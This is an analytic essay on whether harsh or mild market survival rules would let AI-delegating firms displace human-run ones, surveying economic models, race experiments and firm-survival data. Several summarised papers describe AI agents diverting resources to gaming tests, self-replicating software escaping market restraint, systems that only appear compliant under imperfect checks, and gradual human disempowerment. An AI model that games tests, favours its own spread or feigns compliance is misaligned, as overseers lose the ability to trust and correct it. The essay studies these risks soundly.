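Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, asked whether contests with a single winner breed risk-takers. In their first model, a very large population splits into groups of equal size. Each player inherits a gamble, and the player with the highest outcome in each group wins. The winner's offspring inherit the same gamble and replace the whole group.

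In small groups, a risky gamble may lose to a safe option. Suppose one type of player gets 1 for certain, while another gets 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, so both average 1. In a pair with one of each, the safe player wins two times in three. In a group of ten with five of each, a gambler wins whenever at least one of the five gets 2.5, which happens about 87% of the time. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that in large enough groups, the gamble that takes over is the one with the better chance of the very highest outcomes, a property they call tail dominance, even if its overall spread is smaller.

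In the second model, everyone competes for a single place, and selection becomes less reliable. One type inherits a gamble that gives 1 or 2 with equal chances, and the other inherits a gamble that gives 0 or 2 with equal chances. The first gamble is better because its bad outcome is higher and its good outcome is the same. But in a large population someone nearly always gets 2, so the winner's outcome is 2 whichever gamble it inherited. With occasional mutations, the population switches back and forth between the two types and spends about half its time as each. In the model with separate groups, the better gamble would slowly take over, because in some groups nobody gets 2.

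Suppose delegating firms do better on average only because software catches costly errors, and their best years are no better than anyone else's. They have a clear advantage if firms fail when their losses cross a threshold, but almost none if only one of thousands of firms can survive.

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, examined what an observer can infer from winning. In their model, as Liu and Tsay describe it, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early success reinforces itself, for instance through word of mouth. When the strength of reinforcement varies more than merit, the top performers are mostly those with the strongest reinforcement, and the second-best performers have the highest expected merit.

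Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American music charts from 1980 to 2008 that fits this pattern. On average, acts that reached the top 20 placed no higher than 40th to 45th with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the highest predicted position for their next single. The charts measure popularity, not talent, so the evidence for a link with merit is indirect.

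The firms with unequal spreads show the same pattern. Among firms with a result about a third of a spread above the human-run average, 55% delegate, but among those with a result of 2.5, only 37% do. Conversion could therefore go in either direction, depending on which firms owners copy. Owners who copied the industry's top performers would be more likely to copy a human-run firm, while those who copied firms slightly above average would be more likely to delegate.

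### Does delegation widen or narrow the spread?

Delegation's effect on the spread of results matters as much as the size of its average edge. Suppose that delegation raises the average by 0.1 and narrows the spread by a tenth. If the worst 10% of firms close each year, the narrower spread helps delegated firms, and the human-run share falls from half to 1% in about 100 rounds, compared with more than 220 if the spread were unchanged. If only the best 1% survive, delegation is a handicap, and human-run firms make up about 59% of the survivors after one round. If delegation instead widens the spread, harsh cuts would eliminate human-run firms faster than the average edge alone implies, and mild cuts might protect them.

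March, Dekel and Scotchmer, and Denrell and Liu did not study AI, which could plausibly either reduce or increase the variation in firms' results. Software that applies the same procedure to every loan application or stock order should remove some of the variation caused by tired or erratic managers. It may also remove the eccentric judgement that occasionally makes a fortune. But an AI system can carry out a decision across a whole company in minutes, which magnifies the effects of good and bad decisions alike. Firms with better data or staff may also gain more from the same system than weak firms, which would widen the gap between them.

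Firms may face the most risk while they are adopting a new system. Denrell and colleagues recount an earlier simulation by Denrell and March in which some firms had a technology with a fixed payoff and others had one that started lower but improved with use. The improving technology was better in the long run, but firms that had it tended to fail before it paid off, and their share of the population fell. Denrell and colleagues also cite work by Daniel Levinthal and colleagues, who found that selection can eliminate firms that learn and adapt, because the adjustments make results more variable in the short run. Firms that delegate early could fail in the same way, leaving later adopters to benefit from a more mature system.

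The average gain from AI in an experiment isn't enough to distinguish these cases. That would also require the best and worst results, measured for whole firms rather than individual workers. For example, an AI tool might bring a company's weakest salespeople up to the level of its strongest while leaving the company's profits as exposed to a bad product launch as before.

### Firms that share a model

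Thousands of firms that delegate to the same AI system, or to systems with similar training, may make the same mistakes at the same time. Their luck is then no longer independent, so adding more firms doesn't average it out.

Suppose a quarter of the variance in a delegating firm's luck comes from the system it shares with the other delegating firms. With 5,000 firms of each type and independent luck, the average delegating firm would beat the average human-run firm practically every year. With the shared component, it falls behind in about 42% of years, because a bad year for the system hurts all 5,000 at once. If the better half of the industry survives each year and newcomers copy the survivors, human-run firms are still in the majority after ten years about a quarter of the time. With independent luck, they would make up close to 31% of the industry by then.

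In a contest for a single place, shared luck also reduces the number of separate chances at an extreme result. In the extreme case where 50 delegating firms have identical luck and face 50 human-run firms whose luck is independent, the delegating firms get one draw between them, against 50 for the human-run firms. The winner is a delegating firm only about 2% of the time, compared with 56% when all luck is independent.

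Under a loss threshold, the danger is a disaster that hits all the delegating firms at once. If a flaw in the system costs each of them $30 million in one year, their average result falls from a profit of $11 million to a loss of $19 million. Only about 140 of the 5,000 avoid a loss, compared with about 4,200 of the human-run firms. The odds move to 29 to 1 in favour of human-run firms. Eliminating the worse half of firms each year would take about 42 years to move the odds as far in the other direction.

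Human managers' mistakes are correlated too, because managers read the same forecasts, hire the same consultants and, as Alchian described, copy the conventions of successful firms. So shared models put delegating firms at extra risk only to the extent that those firms' errors are more correlated than the errors of human managers.

The result also depends heavily on how many systems are in use. If five unrelated systems each served a fifth of the delegating firms, the same $30 million flaw in one of them would affect 1,000 firms instead of 5,000. Delegating firms would still make up about 45% of the firms that avoided a loss, and nearly all of these delegating firms would use one of the other four systems. Newcomers that copied them would therefore adopt delegation without the flaw.

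## How do models of AI and human disempowerment use the assumption?

Kulveit and colleagues write that companies that keep strict human oversight will probably face a large competitive disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive." They don't say what would make an uncompetitive company close, and neither do most warnings about AI and human control. Mathematical models and simulations need a rule for this, but few use top-share survival.

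### Disadvantage without a survival rule

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, firms compete with firms and states with states, and luck plays no part. The account comes closest to a survival rule in its discussion of investors. AI systems work without rest, and a firm can copy them for the cost of the computing power, so investors will prefer businesses that rely on them. When firms grow in proportion to their results in this way, human-run firms may keep their size while their share of the economy shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy, perhaps through shares or government payments, but direct less and less of the economy.

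No firm has to close for this to happen, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a harsh rule, but it does depend on a lasting edge and plenty of time. In the earlier calculation, with a 2% gap in growth, the human-run share took 232 years to fall to 1%.

Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, depends on a threshold. AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A human-run farm that earns $500 an acre before rent stays open at a rent of $200 an acre but closes at $600, even if it is the best farm in the county.

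Part of the disadvantage of employing people may come from the tax system rather than performance. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers of people pay social security contributions and follow safety and minimum-wage rules, while AI systems face few equivalent costs. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, puts the tax on a worker in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, at about a third of labour cost. Suppose a manager costs a firm $150,000, of which $50,000 is tax. An AI system that does the same job for $110,000 is cheaper for the firm, although the manager would do it for $100,000 after tax. A government could remove this part of the disadvantage by changing the tax.

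Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI's edge over humans to grow because few people will spend years learning a skill they expect software to take over. This makes the human alternative worse before the software has replaced anyone, even if AI doesn't improve.

For states, they again claim a disadvantage without saying what eliminates the weaker state. But they also describe a path that needs no rival state, in which companies that gain from replacing people use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and a government could delegate to AI under pressure from its own industry.

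*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies more clearly on conversion. In its account, firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors and then have "little choice but to align with market pressures." An army without AI "would be outmatched," so governments come to depend on automated defence. Humans lose control through small decisions that each save time or money. The argument only requires owners and generals to believe that they will fall behind without AI, so it would still hold under a soft survival rule, or even if no firms closed. It would fail if the losses from not using AI were too small to notice.

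*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI systems. If such teams outcompete purely human labour while their output drifts from human values, economically important work drifts too. A team counts as human-run if its members make the decisions, and as delegating if they only pass on the assistant's decisions.

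### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes competition among AI systems rather than firms. Evolution by selection requires variation, copies that resemble their originals, and some variants that spread faster than others. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), Hendrycks argues that AI systems in the wild will eventually meet all three conditions. His argument doesn't require ranking the systems or eliminating those below a cutoff, because a variant that spreads slightly faster eventually takes over if it keeps that advantage.

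Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025, in *The Selfish Machine?*, that people choose which AI systems to copy based on the traits they want. They compared this to domestication, which can favour docility. They agreed that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

The dispute continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution. Boudry answered that such systems are "domesticated, not feral" and not yet a Darwinian threat. The three replied that the threat is too serious to leave to intuition.

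Selection intensity can't settle this disagreement, because it determines how fast a population changes, while the direction depends on what the selectors can observe and reward. A dog breeder who keeps only the tamest tenth of each litter selects very intensely, and the dogs get tamer. A customer who can judge an AI system only by its price and a few test results selects for low prices and good test results.

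### Can prices restrain the software?

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether a market can keep out software that favours its own spread. Every machine in their economy makes both consumer goods and new machines, which inherit its software. The software determines the split between the two. In the efficient arrangement, each machine makes one replacement and otherwise produces consumer goods.

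Suppose that a small error produces a machine that makes 1.01 new machines and slightly fewer consumer goods. If buyers could read the software perfectly, such machines would sell for less, firms would use fewer of them, and they would die out. But if buyers see only a noisy signal of what each machine produces, a small deviation is hard to detect. Ely and Szentes prove that, as deviations get smaller, market selection against these machines weakens much faster than their advantage in reproduction.

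An invented formula shows how small deviations can survive the market's restraint. In it, a machine's advantage equals its deviation, and the loss the market imposes equals ten times the deviation squared. A machine that makes 20% too many copies gains 20% and loses 40%, so it disappears. A machine that makes 1% too many gains 1% and loses 0.1%, so its descendants grow by 0.9% more per generation than the other machines. Starting from one machine in 10,000, they make up half of all machines after about 1,030 generations. Better monitoring might raise the multiplier from 10 to 1,000, but deviations below 0.1% would still spread.

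Once the new software is common, a slightly greedier version can invade in turn. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make nothing but machines, and people have nothing to consume.

The variants of software grow in proportion to how fast they reproduce. The theorem doesn't require a cut by rank, so softening the survival rule wouldn't save anyone. Luck would slow the process, since a single machine with a 0.9% advantage would take over only about one time in a hundred, but the error that produced it can recur. The result describes where the economy ends up but not when. If a generation of machines lasted two years, the first step in the example would take 2,000 years, during which governments could ban or recall the software.

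Ely and Szentes's model doesn't include human-run firms. They note that the machines in it assist people in production and don't compete with them. People lose as consumers rather than as managers beaten by rivals.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives prices a more useful role. In the model, each firm has an AI agent that divides the firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and a score from the unauthorised task.

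Suppose labour receives 60% of a firm's revenue and useful AI services receive 30%. If one agent diverts half of its capacity, each remaining unit of its services becomes about 19% more valuable to the firm. If every agent does so, lower demand for workers reduces wages by about 19%, and each remaining unit becomes about 62% more valuable. The higher return gives agents more reason to do useful work, which limits the diversion.

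The model treats luck as a shared loss that becomes more likely as agents divert more. The loss reduces profits but not the score from the unauthorised task, which weakens the restraint on diversion and can create a second equilibrium with high diversion and low consumption. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates imply a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion, though AI models' estimates of AI misbehaviour are weak evidence.

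Pinter's model has no survival rule, so softening selection would not change its results. All its firms are identical, none closes, and no agent's objective ever changes. In Ely and Szentes' economy, by contrast, small differences in software pass to the next generation and build up. Whether prices protect people therefore depends partly on whether AI systems inherit such differences from the systems that build or train them.

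### When helping people is insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show how luck could favour AI systems that benefit people. The competitors in their paper are lineages, groups of AI copies that share a model and its infrastructure. An aligned copy spends some of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on reproducing. A failure can hit a whole lineage at once, and people then restore the copies that have helped them.

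Suppose that in a normal year each self-directed copy leaves two copies and each aligned one leaves one. One year in ten, a failure wipes out every self-directed copy, while people restore every aligned one. A lineage of only self-directed copies doubles each year until the first failure wipes it out, while a fully aligned lineage stays the same size. The fastest long-run growth, about 44% a year, comes from a lineage in which 20% of the copies are aligned.

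This advantage disappears if people restore the wrong systems or if the systems can restore themselves. In the example, if more than about 18% of self-directed copies came back after a failure, selection would favour systems with no alignment at all. Lo and Zhao find both kinds of limit in their model when restoration is the only help people give.

People may also stop choosing carefully which systems to help. Checking which ones deserve it takes effort but benefits everyone, so people who skip the checking do better than those who do it. Strict control can also backfire, because harsh penalties combined with imperfect checks favour systems that only appear compliant.

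Human survival is a separate question in the model. Aligned AI activity raises human population growth, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects strengthen as the ratio of AI systems to people rises. If people needed 30% of AI activity to be aligned but selection settled at 20%, their numbers would fall. They can fall to zero if AI systems can recover without people. If AI systems can't, human decline also weakens the AI population, and its harmful influence fades before people disappear.

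People decline because their growth rate falls below zero, much as a firm closes when its losses use up its reserves, and not because of a rule based on rank. The conclusion depends much more on luck than on harsh selection. Without shared failures, restoration would give aligned copies no advantage.

### Races with one prize

AI race models are closer to Lazear and Rosen's contests. An early one is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, only first place counts, and a team can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The more a team dislikes the idea of a rival winning, the more it gains by cutting back on safety. This dislike, which the paper calls enmity, plays the same role as the spread between prizes in a tournament. If coming second were nearly as good as winning, teams would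 have little reason to take fewer precautions.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 people into a similar race. Participants played as companies in pairs and chose Safe or Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

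The company in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied companies split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that wiped out all of its earnings. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe.

The data didn't support the preregistered predictions. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. Exploratory analysis suggested that the state of the race mattered more. When the two players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence was weaker.

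The penalty for losing this race was mild, because a company that finished behind kept what it had earned along the way. A calculation from the experiment's payoffs shows how this affects which strategy earns more. Suppose the maximum risk is 90%, a race lasts nine rounds, which is the average, and one player always chooses Unsafe. An opponent who starts with Safe and then copies the other player finishes second and keeps 16.6 units. The player who always chooses Unsafe wins, but the risk of a setback reduces its expected payoff to 11.8. If both players always chose Unsafe, each would expect 6.8. If second place meant losing everything, the cautious player would get nothing instead of 16.6, and the best reply to an opponent who always chooses Unsafe would be to do the same. The danger in race models therefore depends on what happens to the loser, which verbal arguments leave vague.

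To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which players copy strategies that earn more, and β sets how sensitive copying is to payoffs. They used a β of 2 as a reference, but a β of 0.01 fitted the data best. At 2, a strategy that earns one unit more is copied in 88% of comparisons. At 0.01, a strategy that earns 10 units more is copied in 52.5%, and even one that leads by the whole prize is copied in only 73%. In the best-fitting model, players also switch to a random strategy 5% of the time. People in the experiment behaved as though selection among strategies were weak, although the race had a large prize for coming first.

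Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven language models and extended it to as many as five players. Some models had similar overall rates of Unsafe play but responded differently to opponents and to being behind. The rate didn't rise or fall steadily as players were added. Several checks also cast doubt on whether the models understood the game. A model could recite the rules correctly and still lose track of the score, and relabelling the answers could change its later choices. These races are therefore poor evidence of how AI-run firms would compete.

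### A simulated market with bankruptcies

Pilgrim and colleagues built an experiment with explicit closures and copying. Twenty AI agents answered one multiplication problem per round for 25 rounds. All used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each received. No prompt mentioned payments or bankruptcy.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token (a short piece of text) the agent wrote cost one unit. An agent left the market when its balance fell below zero. Its replacement received a rewritten copy of a prompt chosen at random from those of the five most profitable survivors.

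Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the accuracy market and fell from 37% to 10% in the token market. The token market did not select on accuracy directly, but selecting for short answers lowered it because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Prompts in the accuracy market came to include instructions to work step by step, while some in the token market included instructions not to explain anything.

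The simulation uses a loss threshold for closure and a ranking for copying. An agent leaves when its money runs out, whatever its rank. It applies the ranking only when a bankruptcy creates a vacancy, and only the top five agents can then be parents.

The break-even threshold was initially severe in both markets: 80% accuracy in the accuracy market and at most 100 tokens per answer in the token market. The average agent lost more than 200 units a round and at that rate would go bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, the average agent in the accuracy market was earning 70 units a round, and there were few bankruptcies left to drive further change. In the token market, the average agent still wrote 160 tokens per answer and lost 60 units a round. Over the whole experiment, turnover averaged about two agents a round in the token market, compared with 0.74 in the accuracy market.

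The formulas for selection intensity give a rough estimate of how much the ranking contributed in the token market. If the worst tenth of agents left each round and newcomers copied any survivor, the intensity would be 0.195. If newcomers copied only the top quarter, it would rise to about 0.30, so the ranking would account for roughly a third of the total. The estimate assumes that profits follow a bell curve and treats twenty agents as a large population.

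Pilgrim and colleagues' control can't check that estimate because it switched off the threshold and the ranking together. Each round, it removed two random agents and copied random survivors. It was meant to test whether rewriting changed the prompts even without selection. Accuracy in these neutral runs rose from 38% to 67%, which was not statistically significant over ten runs, so rewriting might account for up to half of the improvement in the accuracy market. The collapse in the token market went against that trend and differed significantly from the control. Measuring the effects of the threshold and the ranking separately would require another version with real bankruptcies but randomly chosen parents.

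The result would weaken under a softer threshold. If each answer had paid 400 units, the average agent in the token market would have made money from the start, and far fewer places would have opened for copies of the top five. The experiment contains only AI agents, so it doesn't show that AI-run firms displace human-run ones, but it does show that a market can remove a quality that nobody chose to remove. Human oversight could disappear from firms in the same way if it slows decisions and customers pay only for speed.

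*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a market in which weaker competitors lose work but stay in the market. A platform scores AI workers' bids by price and reputation, then adds random noise to the scores before allocating jobs. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values. For two bidders, this produces the same formula as the copying rule, with β equal to one divided by the scale of the noise.

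Unlike a person, a successful AI worker can take many jobs at once. When every job required the same skill, one worker could dominate the market, and the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount) was 0.70. With 64 types of job, it fell to 0.24 because different workers led in different types.

### Harm without elimination

Competition can harm every firm without eliminating any. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, identical firms replace workers with AI to save on wages, but laid-off workers spend less, which lowers every firm's sales. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but shares the lost sales with its rivals, so it automates more than the firms would if they decided together.

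Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and AI does the same job for $15,000. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's goods, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income elsewhere. Each automated job then saves $35,000 and reduces the industry's sales by $17,500. Suppose too that automating a job has an extra cost, which rises from zero for the easiest job to $50,000 for the hardest.

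If all firms agreed on a common automation rate, they would automate 35% of jobs and raise profits by about $3,060 a year per original job. With ten competing firms, each automates 66.5% of its jobs and gains only about $580. As the number of firms grows, the rate approaches 70% and the gain approaches zero.

Each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so this outcome requires neither luck nor a survival rule, and treating losers less harshly wouldn't change it. A survival rule matters only for a firm that ignores its own interest. If nine firms automate 66.5% of jobs and the tenth keeps all of its workers, the tenth earns about $10,500 less per job than it did before AI arrived. If firms close when they make a loss, the tenth closes only if it earned less than about $10,500 per job before AI.

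### Human-run firms against AI-run firms

The eight models and experiments below differ in their competitors, in what happens to the weaker ones, and in the role of luck.

| Model or experiment | Who competes | What happens to the weaker side | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ely and Szentes | Variants of machine software | Its share shrinks | Noise in what buyers observe |
| Lo and Zhao | AI lineages | Its share shrinks | Failures shared by a lineage |
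| Pinter | Identical firms | No side is weaker | A common loss |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Pairs of people | It gets no prize but keeps earlier pay | Race length and setbacks |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts for one AI model | It goes bankrupt, and a copy of a leader replaces it | Variation in the model's answers |
| Chiu and colleagues | AI workers | It gets fewer jobs | Noise in the ranking of bids |
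| *The AI Layoff Trap* | Identical firms | No side is weaker | None |
| Imas and colleagues | Firms of people, AI or both | It disappears if it can't break even | None |

Only Imas and colleagues put firms staffed by people and firms staffed by AI in the same market. They use one survival rule, without luck, so their model can't show how a gentler or harsher rule would change the outcome. It does give a formula for how quickly the best firm size grows as coordination improves, which leaves room for fewer firms. In their example, the best size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members, where c measures how well the members coordinate. That gives 6 members when c is 0.75, 16.5 when it is 0.9 and 174 when it is 0.99.

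Wossnig notes that his model of taxes and wealth ownership in an automating economy leaves out competition between AI-native firms and human-run incumbents. The model has a single business sector that employs both people and AI, so neither kind of firm can drive out the other.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adapts Lazear and Rosen's contest to a person and an AI system competing for the same work. The contest determines who gets a job rather than which firm survives. The person and the AI system have different costs because a developer can spread the expense of training an AI system over many uses. A $100 million training bill comes to $100,000 per use over a thousand uses and $100 per use over a million.

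*Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025) applies the replicator equation to tasks inside firms. AI takes over routine tasks, but its share of complex ones falls from 5% in 2025 to below 1% by 2045 because people earn a higher payoff on them. The forecast that people keep complex work depends on the assumed payoffs and on when the simulation ends. For complex tasks, the human payoff stays at 1.2 while the AI payoff starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.02 a year, so AI would overtake people in 2060, fifteen years after the simulation ends.

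*From Firms to Computation* (2025) distinguishes selection between firms from selection among the people and AI agents inside them. That distinction would let a model track closures and conversions separately.

No published model appears to simulate competition between human-run and AI-run firms under several survival rules. The arithmetic for 10,000 firms compares the rules, but it holds the edge fixed and does not let owners react. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recommends agent-based simulations, in which many simulated actors follow their own rules, to study the effects of different selection pressures. Such a simulation could let human-run firms delegate, cut prices or find a niche before they close, and would need evidence on how often real firms do each of these.

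## Do firms live or die by their rank?

In US manufacturing, plants stay open even when others in their industry make much more from the same inputs. Syverson (2010) reports in his survey *What Determines Productivity?* that, on average across narrowly defined industries, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity made 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. Total factor productivity is output divided by a weighted total of labour, capital and materials. He cites work that puts the ratio above 5 in China and India.

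Some of the productivity gap between firms reflects differences in their workers rather than in how well they are managed. In *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, Fox and Smeets (2011) found that adjusting for workers' schooling, experience and pay reduced the ratio of productivity at the 90th percentile to that at the 10th from 3.27 to 2.68 across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries, which still leaves a wide gap.

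The gap also lasts longer than a year. In the studies Syverson surveys, a plant keeps roughly 60% to 80% of its advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. At 70%, a plant that is 30% below its industry's average would typically be 21% below it a year later and 5% below it after five years.

Syverson also reports that more productive plants are more likely to survive in nearly every country, period and industry that economists have studied. So selection does favour efficiency. But a rule that closes the worst tenth of plants each year is a much stronger assumption, since it always closes a plant at the 5th percentile and never closes one at the 20th.

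### Which plants close?

Most studies measure a plant's output by its revenue because few records include physical quantities, and this can hide differences in efficiency. Suppose one plant makes 1,000 boxes and sells them for $1 each, while another makes 1,100 from the same inputs and sells them for 91 cents each. Their revenues are almost equal, so the second plant's 10% advantage doesn't show.

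Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries whose records give quantities and prices separately, such as boxes, ice and ready-mixed concrete. They used about 17,000 plant observations from the US manufacturing censuses. A plant that was 10% more efficient in physical terms was about 0.3 percentage points less likely to close before the next census, five years later. A plant that could sell 10% more at the same price was about 0.45 points less likely to close, and this estimate was much more precise.

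Survival depends on whether a plant makes money, and efficiency is only one source of profit. An inefficient concrete plant next to a big building site may outlast an efficient one in a town with little construction. This fits Alchian's criterion of positive profits better than it fits a ranking by efficiency.

Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, found that more productive new US firms were more likely to survive, but that relative profitability had no significant effect. New firms often lose money at first, so their early profits may be a poor guide to their prospects. The firms' relative fitness explained only a modest part of the variation in exit rates.

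Strong firms sometimes close. Tariffs hit exporters, which are often more productive than firms that sell only at home. The European Central Bank warned in a February 2026 blog post that when firms exposed to trade shocks shrink or close, the economy loses some of its most productive capacity.

### Which firms grow?

A better firm can also take over an industry by growing while its rivals stay open. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, measured how strongly growth follows productivity. Using about 2 million yearly observations of US manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010, they compared each plant's productivity with its change in employment over the following year, including plants that closed.

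In the 1980s, a young high-tech firm's plant grew 13 percentage points more in a year than the average plant if it was one standard deviation more productive than its industry's average. The difference rose to 16 points in the 1990s and fell to 9 in the 2000s. For plants of mature high-tech firms, it fell from 6 points to 5 and then 3. Outside high-tech, it fell from 10 to 6 points for young firms and stayed near 5 for mature ones.

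European researchers have mostly asked how much of the variation in firms' growth is explained by productivity, and have found that productivity explains very little of it. Bottazzi, Secchi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, studied large samples of Italian and French industrial firms. More efficient firms were persistently more profitable but hardly grew faster. Productivity accounted for only 3% to 5% of the variance in growth.

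Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, extended this work to 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US between 2000 and 2007. They also counted the effect of a firm's long-run average productivity, which the earlier study had left out, and found that productivity explained between 14% and 19% of the variance in sales growth, depending on the country. Selection was no stronger in the US and the UK, which have a reputation for fiercer competition, than in France and Germany.

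The American and European figures can be reconciled because growth rates vary widely for reasons unrelated to productivity. Their standard deviation is about 20 percentage points in the French sample and 40 in the British one. If a firm one standard deviation above average in productivity grows 5 points faster, and growth has a standard deviation of 40 points, productivity explains (5/40)², or about 1.6%, of the variance in growth. So productivity can have a real effect on growth and still be nearly useless for predicting which firms will grow.

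Studies disagree more seriously about whether growth depends on a firm's level of productivity or on changes in it. In Decker and colleagues' data, a plant's level of productivity predicts its growth. Dosi and colleagues found that changes, rather than levels, accounted for nearly all the variation in growth that productivity explained. In their typical industry, being 1% more productive this year goes with about 0.2 percentage points more sales growth, while having been 1% more productive last year goes with about 0.2 points less. A firm that gained and kept a 2% advantage would therefore get about 0.4% extra sales once, then grow no faster than its rivals.

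The two samples differ in ways that could produce this. Dosi and colleagues excluded firms with fewer than 20 employees and couldn't tell a firm that closed from one with missing data, so they missed much of the selection that acts on small, young businesses. Their American sample included only publicly listed firms. Still, the earlier calculations of the decline of human-run organizations all assume that a constant advantage keeps working year after year, and this evidence suggests that it may not for established firms.

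Dosi and colleagues also split each industry's productivity growth into the part from firms improving and the part from better firms gaining share. The median contribution of the second part was 10% in France, 9% in the US and 6% in the UK. In Germany it was slightly negative, meaning that employment moved towards the less productive firms. If AI follows the same pattern, industries will come to delegate decisions mainly because existing firms start delegating, rather than because firms that already delegate gain share.

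### Selection has weakened

Fewer jobs now move each year from shrinking businesses to expanding ones. This could be because businesses' fortunes vary less than before, or because businesses respond less when their fortunes change. Decker and colleagues found that productivity differences between businesses in the same US industry had grown, so they attributed the decline to weaker responses, probably because expanding and shrinking had become more costly.

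Among young high-tech firms, the effect of low productivity on the likelihood of closure also grew from the 1980s to the 1990s, then weakened in the 2000s. By 2010, the weaker response may have been reducing productivity growth in high-tech manufacturing by as much as 2 percentage points a year, although Decker and colleagues warned that their method is least reliable at the end of the period. In the published version, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) describe the evidence for this reduction as only "suggestive."

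Europe shows a similar trend. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) found that the movement of jobs between firms had declined since 2000 in all 19 European countries studied, in most sectors and among firms of most sizes. An earlier version, *Declining Business Dynamism in Europe* (2024), reports that employment had become less responsive to changes in productivity, as in the US, but that productivity changes had also become less varied, unlike in the US. *Firm productivity dynamism in the euro area* (Barrela, Botelho and Lopez-Garcia, 2022) found that euro-area firms change places in the productivity ranking less often than they used to.

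These trends are evidence against the claim that competition will soon eliminate slightly weaker firms. But they were measured before AI agents were widely used, and a technology that made expansion cheap could reverse them.

### A case where the weaker type lost ground

Retail may be the clearest large industry in which one way of organising a business has displaced another. In 1977, firms with a single shop accounted for about half of US retail sales and employment. By 2007, according to the studies that Decker and colleagues cite, their share had fallen to a third. Large national chains, which were about 35% more productive and much less likely to close, gained nearly all of the lost share.

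The arithmetic used for delegation also applies here. When independent shops' share of the market fell from a half to a third over 30 years, their odds halved. That lowered the log odds by 0.69, or about 0.023 a year. At that pace, their share would fall from a half to 1% in about 200 years.

Retail is still far from survival by rank. If the least productive tenth of shops had closed each year, newcomers had copied survivors, and productivity had varied as much among shops as among US factories, the independents' share would have fallen from half to a third in under four years. With twice as much variation, the fall would have taken about six years. It actually took 30, even though the chains' advantage was many times larger than the 2% that the earlier examples gave to delegating firms.

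In some industries, rank determines outcomes more directly. In an auction for a single broadcasting licence, only the highest bidder wins, and a venture fund may back one start-up in a field and reject the rest. But a firm that loses an auction can usually bid in the next one, so even there a low rank does not necessarily put it out of business.

### Three hundred years

We can use the ratio of 1.92 to calculate how quickly closures by rank would eliminate human-run firms from a typical US manufacturing industry. Suppose delegating firms are 2% more productive than human-run ones, each type starts with half of the industry, and the least productive tenth of firms close every year.

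1. The natural logarithm of 1.92 is 0.651. On a bell curve, the 90th and 10th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the spread of productivity is 0.651/2.56, or about 0.254.
2. The logarithm of 1.02 is 0.0198. A 2% edge is therefore 0.0198/0.254, or about 0.078 of the spread.
3. Closing the worst tenth has a selection intensity i of 0.195, as in the earlier table. The log odds of human-run to delegating firms fall by 0.078 × 0.195, or 0.0152, each year.
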